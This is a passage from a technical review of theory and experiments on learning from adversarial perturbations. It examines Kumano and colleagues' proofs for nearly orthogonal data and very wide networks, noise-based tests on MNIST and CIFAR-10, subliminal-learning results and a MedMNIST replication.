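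They conclude that the two classifiers agree on z with probability at least 99.99% if N_adv is at least N and both d and N_adv are large enough. Unlike their theorem for natural samples, this one does not exclude inputs that closely resemble a few training samples.

The rate for the noise term appears to be wrong. Each inner product ⟨Xₙ, z⟩ is a sum of d independent terms and has a typical size of √(d/3). Averaging N_adv of them with random signs divides this by √N_adv, so the noise term should typically be

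√(d / (3N_adv)).

This is larger than the published rate by a factor of about √N_adv. Kumano and colleagues consider a similar estimate in their proof but reject it on the grounds that it ignores the near-orthogonality of the noise vectors. However, being nearly orthogonal to one another doesn't make the vectors less similar to z. Their alternative relies on a lemma that limits the sum of the squared inner products to order d². Each squared weight is of order 1/d², so the weighted sum could be of order 1, but the proof uses 1/d.

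The theorem's conclusion still holds after the correction. The ratio of the perturbation term to the noise term becomes roughly √(d/N), which is at least √N because the theorem requires d > N_adv² and N_adv ≥ N. Kumano and colleagues say that agreement improves as N_adv grows, but with the corrected rate this is true only if the perturbation budget stays fixed. Otherwise, additional noise samples reduce the noise term and the permitted budget by the same factor, so N_adv cancels out of the ratio.

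### What the theorem still assumes about new inputs

Kumano and colleagues call their assumption about the score mild. It holds automatically for the training samples, because near-orthogonality ensures that each has a score of at least (1 − γ)/2. They therefore derive a corollary without a separate assumption about z. If d and N_adv are large enough, a network trained only on perturbed noise classifies the entire natural training set correctly, even with fewer noise vectors than training samples. With the corrected rate, this also requires d to be much larger than N. The condition has to tighten slightly as N grows, since an error rate of 0.01% per sample would mean about five errors in 50,000 samples.

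The assumption is harder to satisfy for new inputs. If z is random noise, its score is typically about √(N/d), which tends to zero when the number of dimensions grows faster than the number of samples. For a larger score, z must share a pattern with the training samples of its class. Near-orthogonality limits the overlap between two samples to about d/N, and the shared pattern must be roughly that strong to keep the score from shrinking. So the theorem can do without the growth assumption, but for new inputs it still requires a class pattern in the data.

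The Gaussian example of Frei and colleagues shows that the two assumptions differ. The score of a new input there is about N/√d, which shrinks when d is much larger than N², so the new theorem doesn't cover this example. Comparing the two terms directly still shows that, with 100 training samples, γ = 0.5, very large d and the largest permitted budget, the new classifier would be right on about 98% of new inputs, however many noise vectors it trained on. With natural samples as base inputs, it was 56%.

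In an appendix, Kumano and colleagues extend the result from uniform noise to sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of some bell curve. This includes Gaussian noise, coin tosses and any bounded random numbers. If the coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, the squared length of each vector is close to d, and typical inner products between vectors are of order √d. These growth rates are the same as for uniform noise, so the rest of the proof still holds.

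### Artificial data with random labels

Kumano and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. Their "natural" samples were also uniform random vectors, with labels assigned by coin toss. They trained a standard network with one hidden layer on these samples, used it to perturb separate noise vectors, and trained a new network on the perturbed vectors. As a control, they trained networks on the unperturbed noise vectors. They measured accuracy on the standard network's training samples.

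| Dimensions | Perturbed noise | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 49% |
| 500 | 69% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% |

These runs used 10,000 noise vectors, 1,000 training samples and an L2 budget of 0.78. The control is good evidence that the new network learned the labels from the perturbations and not from some property of the noise. Accuracy in 10,000 dimensions was 97% with Gaussian noise and 99% with uniform noise and L∞ perturbations. Sparse perturbations that changed 5% of the values gave 93%.

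A second series of runs kept d at 10,000 and varied the number of noise vectors. It makes it possible to check the rate of the noise term. If all training samples have equal weight in q, and all noise vectors have equal weight in the new boundary, the expected accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below

ε√(d/(3N)) / √(ε²/3 + d/(9N_adv)).

The numerator is the average push towards the correct label. In the denominator, ε²/3 comes from the overlaps between the training samples within q, and d/(9N_adv) comes from the noise. The samples here have length √(d/3), so the noise contributes less than it would for an input of length √d. Under the published rate, the noise would contribute d/(9N_adv²) if the two rates agree for a single noise vector.

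| Noise vectors | Measured | Expected, corrected rate | Expected, published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 10 | 54% | 55% | 66% |
| 100 | 65% | 66% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

The corrected rate clearly fits the measurements better. The same formula is within four percentage points of the results Kumano and colleagues got when they varied the budget or the number of training samples. It is less accurate for runs with fewer dimensions. For example, it gives 76% for 500 dimensions, where they measured 69%, and for Gaussian noise it is 12 or 13 points too high in 500 and 1,000 dimensions.

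The formula also suggests why accuracy rises with the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the 1,000 training samples overlap so much that their sum q contains little information about each label. In 10,000 dimensions, they overlap far less. The standard network fitted every label in all four cases, so accuracy was limited by how much information about the labels the perturbations could hold.

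None of the successful runs satisfied the theorem's conditions. With 10,000 noise vectors, d > N_adv² would require more than 100 million dimensions, and including the constants raises this to at least 900 million, even for the most favourable slope. The 1,000 training samples were also too close together for the theorem to apply to the standard classifier. The runs with one and ten noise vectors satisfied d > N_adv², but those networks scored only 52% and 54%. The theorem doesn't cover those runs either, because it also requires at least as many noise vectors as training samples.

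This isn't evidence against the mechanism. The estimate above uses the same two terms and predicts most of the results well, so the two-term boundary seems to hold approximately even far outside the range the proof covers. But the experiment can't confirm the theorem under the theorem's assumptions.

The random labels also limit the result. No rule connects these samples with their labels, so no classifier could do better than 50% on new samples. An accuracy of 99% means the new network recovered labels the standard network had memorised, as the corollary predicts. Wallace's experiment with 32 randomly labelled points had a similar outcome. This dataset has no class features, yet Kumano and colleagues take the recovery of training labels as a sign that the perturbations contain many of them.

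### Digits, clothes and photographs

The tests on real images avoid this problem because the test images have labels that a classifier can predict. Kumano and colleagues used a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a WideResNet, a wider relative of the ResNet-50, for CIFAR-10. They tried both random and shifted targets on natural images, but only random targets on noise. All figures are percentage accuracies on clean, correctly labelled images.

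| Base inputs | Targets | Norm | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | random | L0 | 28.4 | 10.5 | 54.9 |
| Natural | random | L2 | 92.9 | 54.8 | 77.1 |
| Natural | random | L∞ | 89.1 | 61.4 | 77.2 |
| Natural | shifted | L0 | 0.71 | 1.31 | 16.8 |
| Natural | shifted | L2 | 38.4 | 25.1 | 42.8 |
| Natural | shifted | L∞ | 10.3 | 22.9 | 51.5 |
| Noise | random | L0 | 33.2 | 26.2 | 9.87 |
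| Noise | random | L2 | 27.9 | 30.2 | 10.2 |
| Noise | random | L∞ | 31.9 | 26.2 | 9.74 |

The L2 budgets were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, respectively. In the same order, the L∞ budgets were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the L0 attacks could change 10, 35 and 150 pixels.

On natural CIFAR-10 images with L2 attacks, Kumano and colleagues' results are close to those of Ilyas and colleagues for shifted targets (42.8% against 43.7%) and higher for random ones (77.1% against 63.3%). Kumano and colleagues drew their random targets only from the nine wrong classes, so in their version an image's visible content is mildly misleading about its assigned label. The networks also differ, so the cause of the higher score is unclear.

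Sparse attacks gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, a new network learned the classes with 54.9% accuracy from attacks that changed at most 150 pixels. With shifted targets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell to about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. To score that low, the network must have systematically chosen wrong classes, most likely because it learned the shifted labels from the visible digits and clothes.

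The noise test worked on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. All six scores lie between 26% and 34%, although the networks had never seen a digit or a piece of clothing. Kumano and colleagues report the pure-noise control only for the artificial data. A control would be useful here too, because a network trained on meaningless labels may assign all pictures of one digit to a single arbitrary class, and a few of those assignments could be right by luck. However, luck is unlikely to explain six scores this high.

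For sparse attacks, using noise instead of natural images as the base raised the score from 28.4% to 33.2% on MNIST and from 10.5% to 26.2% on Fashion-MNIST. Kumano and colleagues suggest that a few changed pixels can't override clothes that fill most of the picture, whereas noise has no such competing content.

For the other attacks, accuracy was much lower with noise than with natural images. On MNIST with L2 perturbations, it fell from 92.9% to 27.9%. When Kumano and colleagues increased the number of noise images from 60,000 to 1.2 million for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose in several settings but hardly changed in others. They think better tuning might remove the inconsistency. The theorem can't be used to predict these results because it requires nearly orthogonal images, and even 60,000 images of 784 pixels are far too many to meet that condition.

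### The failure on CIFAR-10

None of the noise tests worked on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test pictures, random guessing would usually score within 0.3 points of 10%, and all three scores are in that range. The original experiment used CIFAR-10, so this failure matters more than the modest successes on simpler pictures.

The results with shifted targets suggest that label information leaking from natural images is at most a partial explanation. The networks scored 42.8% with L2 attacks and 51.5% with L∞ attacks, far above the roughly 16% that broad visible features could supply alone.

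The small size of the L2 perturbations may have contributed to the chance-level accuracy on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 noise image has a length of about 32, so an L2 perturbation of 0.5 is less than 2% of that length, while the L2 perturbations on MNIST are 12% of the noise's length. But an L∞ perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, or 17% of the noise's length, and the network trained on such perturbations also scored no better than chance.

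Kumano and colleagues suggest two related causes: noise differs from natural images, and the classifier cannot extract from noise any features that work on photographs. A network trained on noise never has to respond to edges, textures or large areas of one colour, so its response to a photograph may be almost arbitrary. This is consistent with the failed attempt, cited by Engstrom and colleagues, to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on Gaussian noise.

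The perturbations themselves may also differ. In the theorem, every perturbation is a multiple of the same vector q, whether the attack starts from a frog or from noise. In a deep network, the direction of the attack depends on the base input. A standard classifier is trained on photographs, and nothing in its training determines how it should respond near an image of pure noise. Perturbations of noise may therefore contain fewer patterns of the target class, in which case the noise test would fail even if perturbations of photographs contained many useful patterns.

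A failed noise test is therefore weak evidence against the feature hypothesis. Success supports the hypothesis more strongly, because it is hard to see how networks could learn to recognise real digits from perturbed noise if the perturbations contained no digit patterns.

### Features that the attack writes into noise

Replacing natural images with noise can't prevent the kind of leakage that Goh measured, in which the attack strengthens visible features of the target class. In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues point out that, starting from data with no features, "one can encode robust features within small perturbations."

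Noise may even make such features easier to learn. In the cat-and-dog example, a change of 0.1 was hard to notice next to a visible feature of size 1. Noise contains no cats or dogs, so the feature's starting value is only a random fluctuation. If that fluctuation is smaller than the differences between real pictures, the same change of 0.1 stands out more. Repeating Goh's experiment on perturbed noise, using only features known to be robust, could show how much this matters.

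Noise images have no true class from which to shift the target, so the noise test has no equivalent of the shifted-target control. A score of 28% on MNIST is evidence that the perturbations contain patterns of the target class, but it doesn't show whether those patterns are robust or non-robust. Kumano and colleagues say they don't consider this distinction, and the feature hypothesis doesn't require it. But Ilyas and colleagues made the stronger claim that the useful patterns are non-robust, and their shifted-target experiment remains better evidence for that claim than the noise test.

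### Noise that carries no perturbation

In subliminal learning, a student also learns to recognise digits by training on noise images, but the noise is unperturbed and the information comes from the teacher's extra outputs. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the MNIST experiment of Cloud and colleagues with 100 random seeds. The student matched three of these extra outputs on 60,000 uniform noise images, then classified an average of 55% of real test digits correctly, with runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

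In these runs, the teacher and student started from identical weights. Kitkana and Arora found that the updates training the student to imitate the three outputs also tended, very slightly, to improve its digit classification. When they removed the part of each update that improved classification, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, although it imitated the three outputs as well as before.

A student that starts from the same weights as its teacher learns much less if the teacher then moves too far from those weights. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, varied the size of the teacher's training steps. Making the steps about 33 times larger barely changed the teacher's accuracy (94.3% to 94.8%) but cut the student's from 54.3% to 10.4%. The student can use the teacher's outputs only while the two networks represent images similarly.

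In the noise test, the labels are random and the information is in the altered pixels. Kumano and colleagues' theorem holds for any initial weights of the two networks, because training for long enough leads to the same kind of boundary from any starting point. There is no such guarantee for deep networks. Reusing a random seed may accidentally give both networks the same initial weights, so the noise test should use different seeds for the standard classifier and the new one.

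## A proof for any data distribution, at the price of very wide networks (2024–2025)

Kumano and colleagues' second proof places no condition on the data distribution. They presented it at NeurIPS in 2024 and revised the paper in January 2025. Instead of near-orthogonality, the proof requires networks with a very large number of hidden neurons. Such networks can fit their training data while each weight barely changes, which makes it possible to write a formula for both classifiers.

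### Lazy training

The network has the same two-layer form as in the earlier proof, with a bias aᵢ added to each neuron:

f(x) = α₁φ(v₁·x + a₁) + … + αₘφ(vₘ·x + aₘ).

Here φ is a ReLU or a leaky ReLU with slope γ. Training changes the weight vectors vᵢ and the biases aᵢ. The output weights αᵢ stay at their random starting values, which have a typical size of 1/√m.

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. If no neuron ever switched during training, the network's output would be a linear function of the trainable weights, which is easy to analyze. A wide network comes close to this because its output is a sum of many small contributions, so it can change a lot while each neuron changes very little. For network inputs of length about √d, training for a time T moves a neuron's input by at most about dT/√m, where m is the width. A neuron's input typically starts at a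 size of about 1, so almost all neurons keep their initial on or off state when m is large enough.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named this behaviour lazy training, which they define as training that keeps a model close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. They also show that width alone doesn't cause it. A two-layer network becomes lazy as its width m grows if its output weights shrink like 1/√m, as they do here, but if those weights shrink like 1/m, the neurons keep moving substantially at any width.

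### What a perturbation contains

The earlier proof attacked a formula for the decision boundary. This one uses an ordinary attack, a single step of length ε along the network's gradient at the training sample xₙ:

rₙ = ε tₙ ∇f(xₙ)/‖∇f(xₙ)‖,

where tₙ is the target label. One step can be enough to fool networks of this kind. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves this for networks with random weights, which behave almost linearly over large regions of the input space.

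The formulas are simplest for the identity loss, −y·f(x). It is an unusual choice because it has no minimum, so training keeps pushing every sample's output further in the direction of its label with the same force. Kumano and colleagues prove that if the network is wide enough, the perturbation points along

(T_f/N) Σ yₖΦ(xₙ, xₖ)xₖ + ξₙ,

apart from its sign. T_f is the standard classifier's training time, and the sum runs over all N training samples. The factor Φ measures how similarly a random neuron responds to two inputs. For a ReLU, it is the probability that the neuron is switched on for both. The covariance in the proof gives these values for two inputs of length √d:

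| Cosine between the inputs | Φ |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0 (orthogonal) | 0.33 |
| −1 (opposite) | 0.25 |

A perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the whole training set. Samples similar to xₙ have somewhat larger weights, but no weight is more than twice another. If most cosines are close to zero, the weights are almost equal, and the sum points roughly from the average of one class to the average of the other. An attack on two Gaussian classes with equal variances points in the same direction.

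The remainder ξₙ comes largely from the random starting weights. Its length is of order 1, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the weighted sum can have length up to order T_f√d. Kumano and colleagues conclude that longer training and more dimensions bring the perturbation closer to the weighted sum. But the factor √d is an upper limit, since an average of samples of length √d can be no longer than √d. If the labelled samples largely cancel, the sum may be short, and the remainder then dominates.

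Perturbations that consist only of the remainder can still be easy to fit. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can perfectly separate one-step perturbations by label, even when they come from a two-layer network with random weights. Random weights contain no information about the classes, so a second classifier could fit all these perturbations and still be useless on clean data.

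### When the two classifiers agree

Kumano and colleagues study two training sets for the new classifier. One contains perturbed images, as in the original experiment. The other contains only the perturbations rₙ, labeled tₙ, with no image or noise underneath, which directly tests whether perturbations alone are enough for the classifier to learn from.

With bare perturbations, the identity loss and very wide networks, the derivation has three steps.

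1. **Write down the standard classifier.** After training, its output at an input z is approximately T_f times

   f̂(z) = (1/N) Σ yₙΦ(xₙ, z)⟨xₙ, z⟩.

2. **Write down the new classifier.** It has the same form, with perturbations in place of samples and target labels in place of true ones. After training for a time T_g, its output is approximately

   (T_g/N) Σ tₙΦ(rₙ, z)⟨rₙ, z⟩.

3. **Insert the formula for rₙ.** The target labels cancel, as they did in the proof for nearly orthogonal data. What remains is a positive multiple of

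   ĝ(z) = (1/N²) Σₙ Φ(rₙ, z) Σₖ yₖΦ(xₙ, xₖ)⟨xₖ, z⟩.

The approximations leave out several smaller terms, so the theorem needs conditions to ensure that these can't change either classifier's answer. For random target labels, the two classifiers give z the same label with high probability if

- **the standard classifier has a large enough margin:** |f̂(z)| > 1 + 1/T_f
- **the new classifier has a large enough margin:** |ĝ(z)| > 1/T_f + (√d/ε)(1/T_g + 1/√N)
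- **the scores agree:** f̂(z) and ĝ(z) have the same sign.

The right-hand sides of the margin conditions leave out constants and logarithms. These conditions exclude inputs near either classifier's boundary. When both hold, each classifier gives z the sign of its score, so the same proof shows that the two classifiers disagree if their scores have opposite signs.

The formula for ĝ should divide each term in the sum over n by the length of the gradient at xₙ, because the attack rescales every gradient to length ε. The full proof moves this length outside the sum, although it can differ between samples. The formula is therefore exact only when all the gradients have the same length, as they do in the worked examples below.

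For perturbed images, xₙ + rₙ replaces rₙ inside Φ, and the term 1/√N in the new classifier's margin condition becomes

√(Σ(⟨xₙ, z⟩ + 1)²) / N.

This term comes from the mislabelled images. It shrinks as N grows because the target labels are random, but for images of length √d it can be as large as order d/√N. Kumano and colleagues therefore expect training on perturbed images to require more samples than training on the perturbations alone.

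For two CIFAR-10 classes, N is 10,000 and the usual budget ε is about 2 after rescaling, so √d/ε is about 28. If the hidden constant is 1, |ĝ(z)| must exceed about 0.28 times the root-mean-square similarity between z and the training images. For a ReLU network, it can't exceed 0.25 times that similarity, so no input meets the condition and the theorem guarantees nothing at this scale. The condition is pessimistic because it assumes the longest possible gradient.

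A more general version of the theorem allows any target labels, including shifted ones. With shifted labels, the effect of the mislabelled images doesn't average out, and its size stays at about |f̂(z)| however many samples there are. If every value of Φ is about 1/3, ĝ(z) is about a third of f̂(z), and the margin condition requires a perturbation about three times as long as the image itself, again taking the hidden constant to be 1. So this theorem doesn't explain the 43.7% accuracy with shifted targets on CIFAR-10 either.

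### The two proofs compared

Both proofs by Kumano and colleagues concern two classes and two-layer networks with a fixed output layer, trained by gradient flow.

| | Proof for nearly orthogonal data | Proof for wide networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nearly orthogonal, before and after the attack | Any |
| Attack | One step based on a formula for the boundary | One step along the network's gradient |
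| Budget | At most of order √(d/N) | Any, but the margin condition favours order √d or more |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Any differentiable loss that never rises as a sample's score becomes more correct |
| Biases | None | Allowed |
| Activation | Leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Width | Any even number of neurons | More than about d²(T_f + T_g)² for the identity loss |
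| Condition on the test input | Signed and unsigned similarities grow at the same rate, with some exceptions (random targets) | Two margin conditions and an agreement condition |

Kumano and colleagues describe the wide-network assumptions as substantially milder, except for the width. That is fair for most of the rows, but "any" in the data row applies only to the training set, and the last row limits which test inputs the theorem covers.

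### How wide the networks have to be

For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the required width d² is about 9.4 million neurons before including constants, logarithms and training time. A two-layer network of this width has about 29 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as a ResNet-50. If both networks train for one unit of time, the factor (T_f + T_g)² raises the width to about 38 million. For ImageNet images with 150,528 numbers each, d² is about 23 billion.

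Networks trained with other losses can be narrower. With a logistic loss, each sample has less effect on the weights once the network classifies it confidently. If the classes are easy to separate, the total effect stays small, and so does the required width. Kumano and colleagues add that researchers don't know in general how long such a network must train to reach a given loss, so nobody can calculate the required width in advance.

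The required width also depends on the data. The detailed version of the condition uses the squared average similarity between z and the training samples in place of d². Images with a lot in common can have similarities of order d, while independent random vectors have similarities of only about √d. For such vectors, the condition requires a width of order d, or about 3,000 neurons for CIFAR-10's dimensions before the other factors are included.

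The published width m is probably too small for the theorem as stated. The full proof assumes that only about √m neurons switch during training. But a neuron's input can move by up to about dT/√m, and its starting values are spread over a range of about 1, so about dT√m neurons could switch, dT times as many as the proof assumes. Each of them can change the output by about dT/m, for a total of up to (dT)²/√m. The margin conditions allow only a constant total, so the width would have to be about (dT)⁴, or roughly 90 trillion neurons for CIFAR-10 with T = 1.

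The main argument still holds after this correction. The error goes to zero as the width goes to infinity, the case Kumano and colleagues use to sketch the proof. Even at widths only moderately above (dT)², the error is small compared with the largest possible scores, which are of order dT. Only inputs with weak scores need the much greater width.

### Where the data distribution returns

The conditions on f̂(z) and ĝ(z) depend on how z relates to the labelled training samples. Both scores add up the same similarities, but f̂ gives more weight to training samples that are similar to z, while ĝ gives more weight to those that are similar to the training samples in general.

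A small example shows when this matters. Suppose the training set has six orthogonal samples of length √d, three horses labelled +1 and three frogs labelled −1. The networks use ReLUs, and the new classifier trains on bare perturbations much shorter than √d. Φ(rₙ, z) is then about 3/8 for every perturbation, so ĝ gives all six samples equal weight. Both test inputs below also have length √d.

| | Cosines with the horses | Cosines with the frogs | f̂(z)/d | ĝ(z)/d |
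|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Input B | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.0066 | −0.0009 |

Input A has a positive similarity to every horse and a slightly negative similarity to every frog. All six samples therefore count towards "horse", so any positive weights give that answer.

Input B closely resembles one horse and slightly resembles all three frogs. The standard classifier gives that horse a weight of 0.43 and each frog a weight of 0.36, so the horse outweighs the frogs by 0.34 (0.8 × 0.43) to 0.30 (0.84 × 0.36). With equal weights, the frogs outweigh the horse by 0.84 to 0.80. Both scores grow in proportion to d, so in enough dimensions both margin conditions hold, and the two classifiers give Input B different labels.

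They disagree because each perturbation depends on the standard classifier's gradient at the training sample where the attack started, not at z. The perturbation from the similar horse would push the new classifier towards the right answer for B, but the perturbations from the other five samples together push it more strongly towards the wrong one.

Kumano and colleagues give a simpler test that guarantees agreement:

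|Σ yₙ⟨xₙ, z⟩| / max Σ λ(xₙ, x)|⟨xₙ, z⟩| > (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The maximum is over x, which can be z or any training sample, and λ is a factor between 0.34 and 1. The numerator is large when z is similar to one class and opposed to the other. The right side is 1 for a ReLU and 1/3 for a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.5. It approaches zero as the slope approaches 1, because the neurons become linear and both scores follow the same linear rule.

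Like the growth assumption in the earlier proof, this test compares a signed sum of similarities with an unsigned one. The wide-network proof requires no such assumption about the whole dataset, but it requires a similar condition at each test input.

The test is hard to pass with ordinary images. If brightness values run from 0 to 1, no two images have a negative inner product, so every image counts toward its own class and against the other. For a ReLU network, z's total similarity to one class must then be at least twice its total similarity to the other. Compared pixel by pixel, a photograph of a horse is unlikely to be that much more similar to other horses than to frogs. Subtracting the average image would help. The test is also sufficient but not necessary, so the two classifiers may agree on inputs that fail it.

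A higher input dimension d doesn't guarantee large margins either. Kumano and colleagues say it consistently helps, because the scores grow in proportion to d while the thresholds don't. This holds if z's similarities to the training samples are of order d and mostly point towards the same label. If z is unrelated to the training samples, each similarity is of order √d with a random sign, and f̂(z) is only about √(d/N)/3. For CIFAR-10's dimensions and 50,000 samples, that is about 0.08, well below the required margin of at least 1.

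### Data for which bare perturbations teach nothing

The four-cluster example of Frei and colleagues shows how much can depend on the data. It has positive clusters around ±μ₁ and negative clusters around ±μ₂. Suppose the clusters are equally large and very tight, and μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal with length √d.

A wide ReLU network can classify these data. Its score f̂ is d/16 at the two positive centres and −d/16 at the two negative ones. If the remainder ξₙ is negligible, its perturbations point in these directions:

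| Starting cluster | Target +1 | Target −1 |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | towards μ₁ | towards −μ₁ |
| −μ₁ | towards −μ₁ | towards μ₁ |
| μ₂ | towards −μ₂ | towards μ₂ |
| −μ₂ | towards μ₂ | towards −μ₂ |

Each direction appears once in each target column, so with random targets a perturbation towards μ₁ is as likely to have the label −1 as +1. No learner could predict the classes from bare perturbations, although the standard classifier is accurate and every perturbation pushes it towards the target label. This is consistent with the theorem, because ĝ is zero on average at all four centres and the new classifier's margin condition fails.

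Adding the images back makes learning possible. Among samples from the cluster around μ₁, those labelled +1 then lie slightly further from the origin than those labelled −1, and the new network can use this difference. At μ₁, ĝ for perturbed images is about d/256, which has the right sign. With enough samples, the margin condition can hold too. The image under a perturbation can therefore supply the context needed to interpret the perturbation, as well as misleading content.

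The class information in this example is entirely nonlinear. Photographs probably contain both linear and nonlinear patterns, so their bare perturbations may keep only some of the class information.

### Experiments on small networks

Kumano and colleagues tested the theorem on two kinds of Gaussian data and on two pairs of image classes, the digits 1 and 2 from MNIST and T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. In the mean-shifted Gaussian data, every coordinate has a mean of 0.3 in one class and −0.3 in the other, with a variance of 1. In the zero-mean data, all samples come from the same Gaussian distribution and a coin toss decides each label.

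| Data | New training set | Dimensions | L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-shifted Gaussian | bare perturbations | 100 | 0.01 |
| Mean-shifted Gaussian | perturbed samples | 5,000 | 0.7 |
| Zero-mean Gaussian | bare perturbations | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Zero-mean Gaussian | perturbed samples | 10,000 | 10 |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | both kinds | 784 | 0.14 |

The main runs used ReLU networks with 100 hidden neurons and the identity loss. There were 1,000 training samples in the first row and 10,000 in the other Gaussian rows. Kumano and colleagues varied one setting at a time, including the width, budget, slope, number of samples and training time, and repeated some runs with the logistic loss. They measured the new classifier's accuracy on the standard classifier's clean training samples and how often the two classifiers agreed on new inputs.

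For mean-shifted data and bare perturbations, they report that the classifiers agreed more closely as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, and that the agreement was more stable when the networks were wide enough. Extra dimensions also make the classes easier to separate, raising the best possible accuracy on new samples from 83% in 10 dimensions to 99.9% in 100. The closer agreement, and any rise in the new classifier's accuracy, could therefore reflect easier data as well as better perturbations.

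The attacks in these runs were very weak. In 100 dimensions, each class centre lies at a distance of 3 from the best boundary, 300 times the perturbation budget of 0.01, so almost no perturbation within that budget would change the standard classifier's prediction. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't require attacks to succeed.

The networks also had only 100 neurons, far fewer than the theorem requires. With the smaller of the two learning rates, 1,000 steps correspond to a training time of about 100 per network, even without counting momentum, and the width condition then requires about 400 million neurons. A typical weight vector starts with a length of about 1 and would move by about 15, whereas in lazy training it would barely move. Kumano and colleagues say that about 100 neurons are enough to verify their theorems for high-dimensional Gaussian data. The experimental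 result suggests that perturbation learning works on these data in narrow networks too, but probably not for the reason given in the proof.

On the zero-mean data, as in the earlier noise test with random labels, accuracy measures only how many memorised labels the new classifier recovers. For very wide ReLU networks and as many samples as dimensions, the formulas for f̂ and ĝ imply that the standard classifier gets about 93% of its training labels right. A classifier trained on its bare perturbations would get about 84% right, because ĝ gives no extra weight to a sample that is identical to the input. The two classifiers would almost always agree on new samples, even though new samples have no correct label.

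The tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST used real images, but digits such as 1 and 2 differ clearly even when compared pixel by pixel, as do T-shirts and ankle boots. The budget of 0.14 was also about one-fourteenth of the 2.0 that Kumano and colleagues used for ten-class MNIST in their earlier paper.

They chose the best result from several learning rates for each measurement and reported no error bars, citing the amount of computation required. Selecting runs by their accuracy on clean data can make perturbation learning look more reliable than it is. But the runs included a useful control with a perturbation budget of zero, where the samples are unchanged and have random labels, so accuracy should stay near 50%.

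### Raw pixels and learned features

Kumano and colleagues name the very wide networks their proof requires as its main limitation, followed by the restriction to two layers. Perturbation learning experiments on photographs usually use deeper networks that are not especially wide.

The shallow network also limits which features the proof covers. Its perturbations are sums of training images, so they can contain only patterns of pixel values. A deep network can respond to an ear or a wheel wherever it appears. If half the horses in a dataset face left and half face right, their average may be a blur, but a deep network could still detect a horse's head in either position. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only low-level features, while researchers generally think that attacks on deep networks exploit high-level ones.

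Lazy training adds to this limitation because the neurons hardly change, so the network can't develop new feature detectors. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse in the lazy regime, where they did no better than some classical linear methods. They think lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult high-dimensional tasks. If a standard classifier needs learned features to recognise photographs well, a theory that leaves out feature learning can't account for all the class information in the classifier's perturbations.

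## Which perturbations carry class features on real images (2023–2026)

Neither proof by Kumano and colleagues covers deep networks trained on photographs, so only experiments can show whether their perturbations also contain class patterns. Since 2023, researchers have varied the kind of picture, the strength of the attack and how the new network learns in these experiments.

### Medical images

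In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images: microscope images of colon tissue (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasounds (BreastMNIST).

For each set, they trained a WideResNet on 32×32-pixel images and kept only the training images it classified correctly. The attack ran for 100 steps with an L∞ budget of 4/255. The new network had the same architecture as the first.

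They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so a network can't raise its score by always choosing the most common diagnosis. On clean test images, the new network scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would score 50%. It also scored well above chance on the other three sets, and a budget of 8/255 gave the same overall result.

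Mouton and colleagues tried 32 combinations of settings for each set and chose the best by its score on validation images. If those images were clean and correctly labelled, the choice favoured networks that had learned the true classes. This may have raised the scores, but it can't have produced the result on its own.

They conclude that the new network must have relied on non-robust features alone. Their design doesn't justify this, because an attack can also strengthen visible features of a random target, as Goh measured on CIFAR-10. The risk may be greater here because a budget of 4/255 lets the attack shift the average colour of a tissue image by 0.016, compared with 0.009 for the L2 budget that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. If the tissue types differ in average colour, the new network could learn from that shift. The experiment has no shifted-target set or noise test to show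 how much this matters.

For the two sets with two classes, the interpretation of the result depends on whether the random target could be the true class, which Mouton and colleagues leave unclear. If it could, about half of the X-rays kept their correct label, and strengthened visible features could have helped. If it couldn't, every label was reversed, as in a shifted-target set, and the visible content of each X-ray would have led a model to the wrong answer. The 81.62% would then be strong evidence for invisible patterns. Mouton and colleagues write that visible features became uncorrelated with the new labels, which fits the first reading, but also that the whole dataset would look mislabelled to a specialist, which fits the second.

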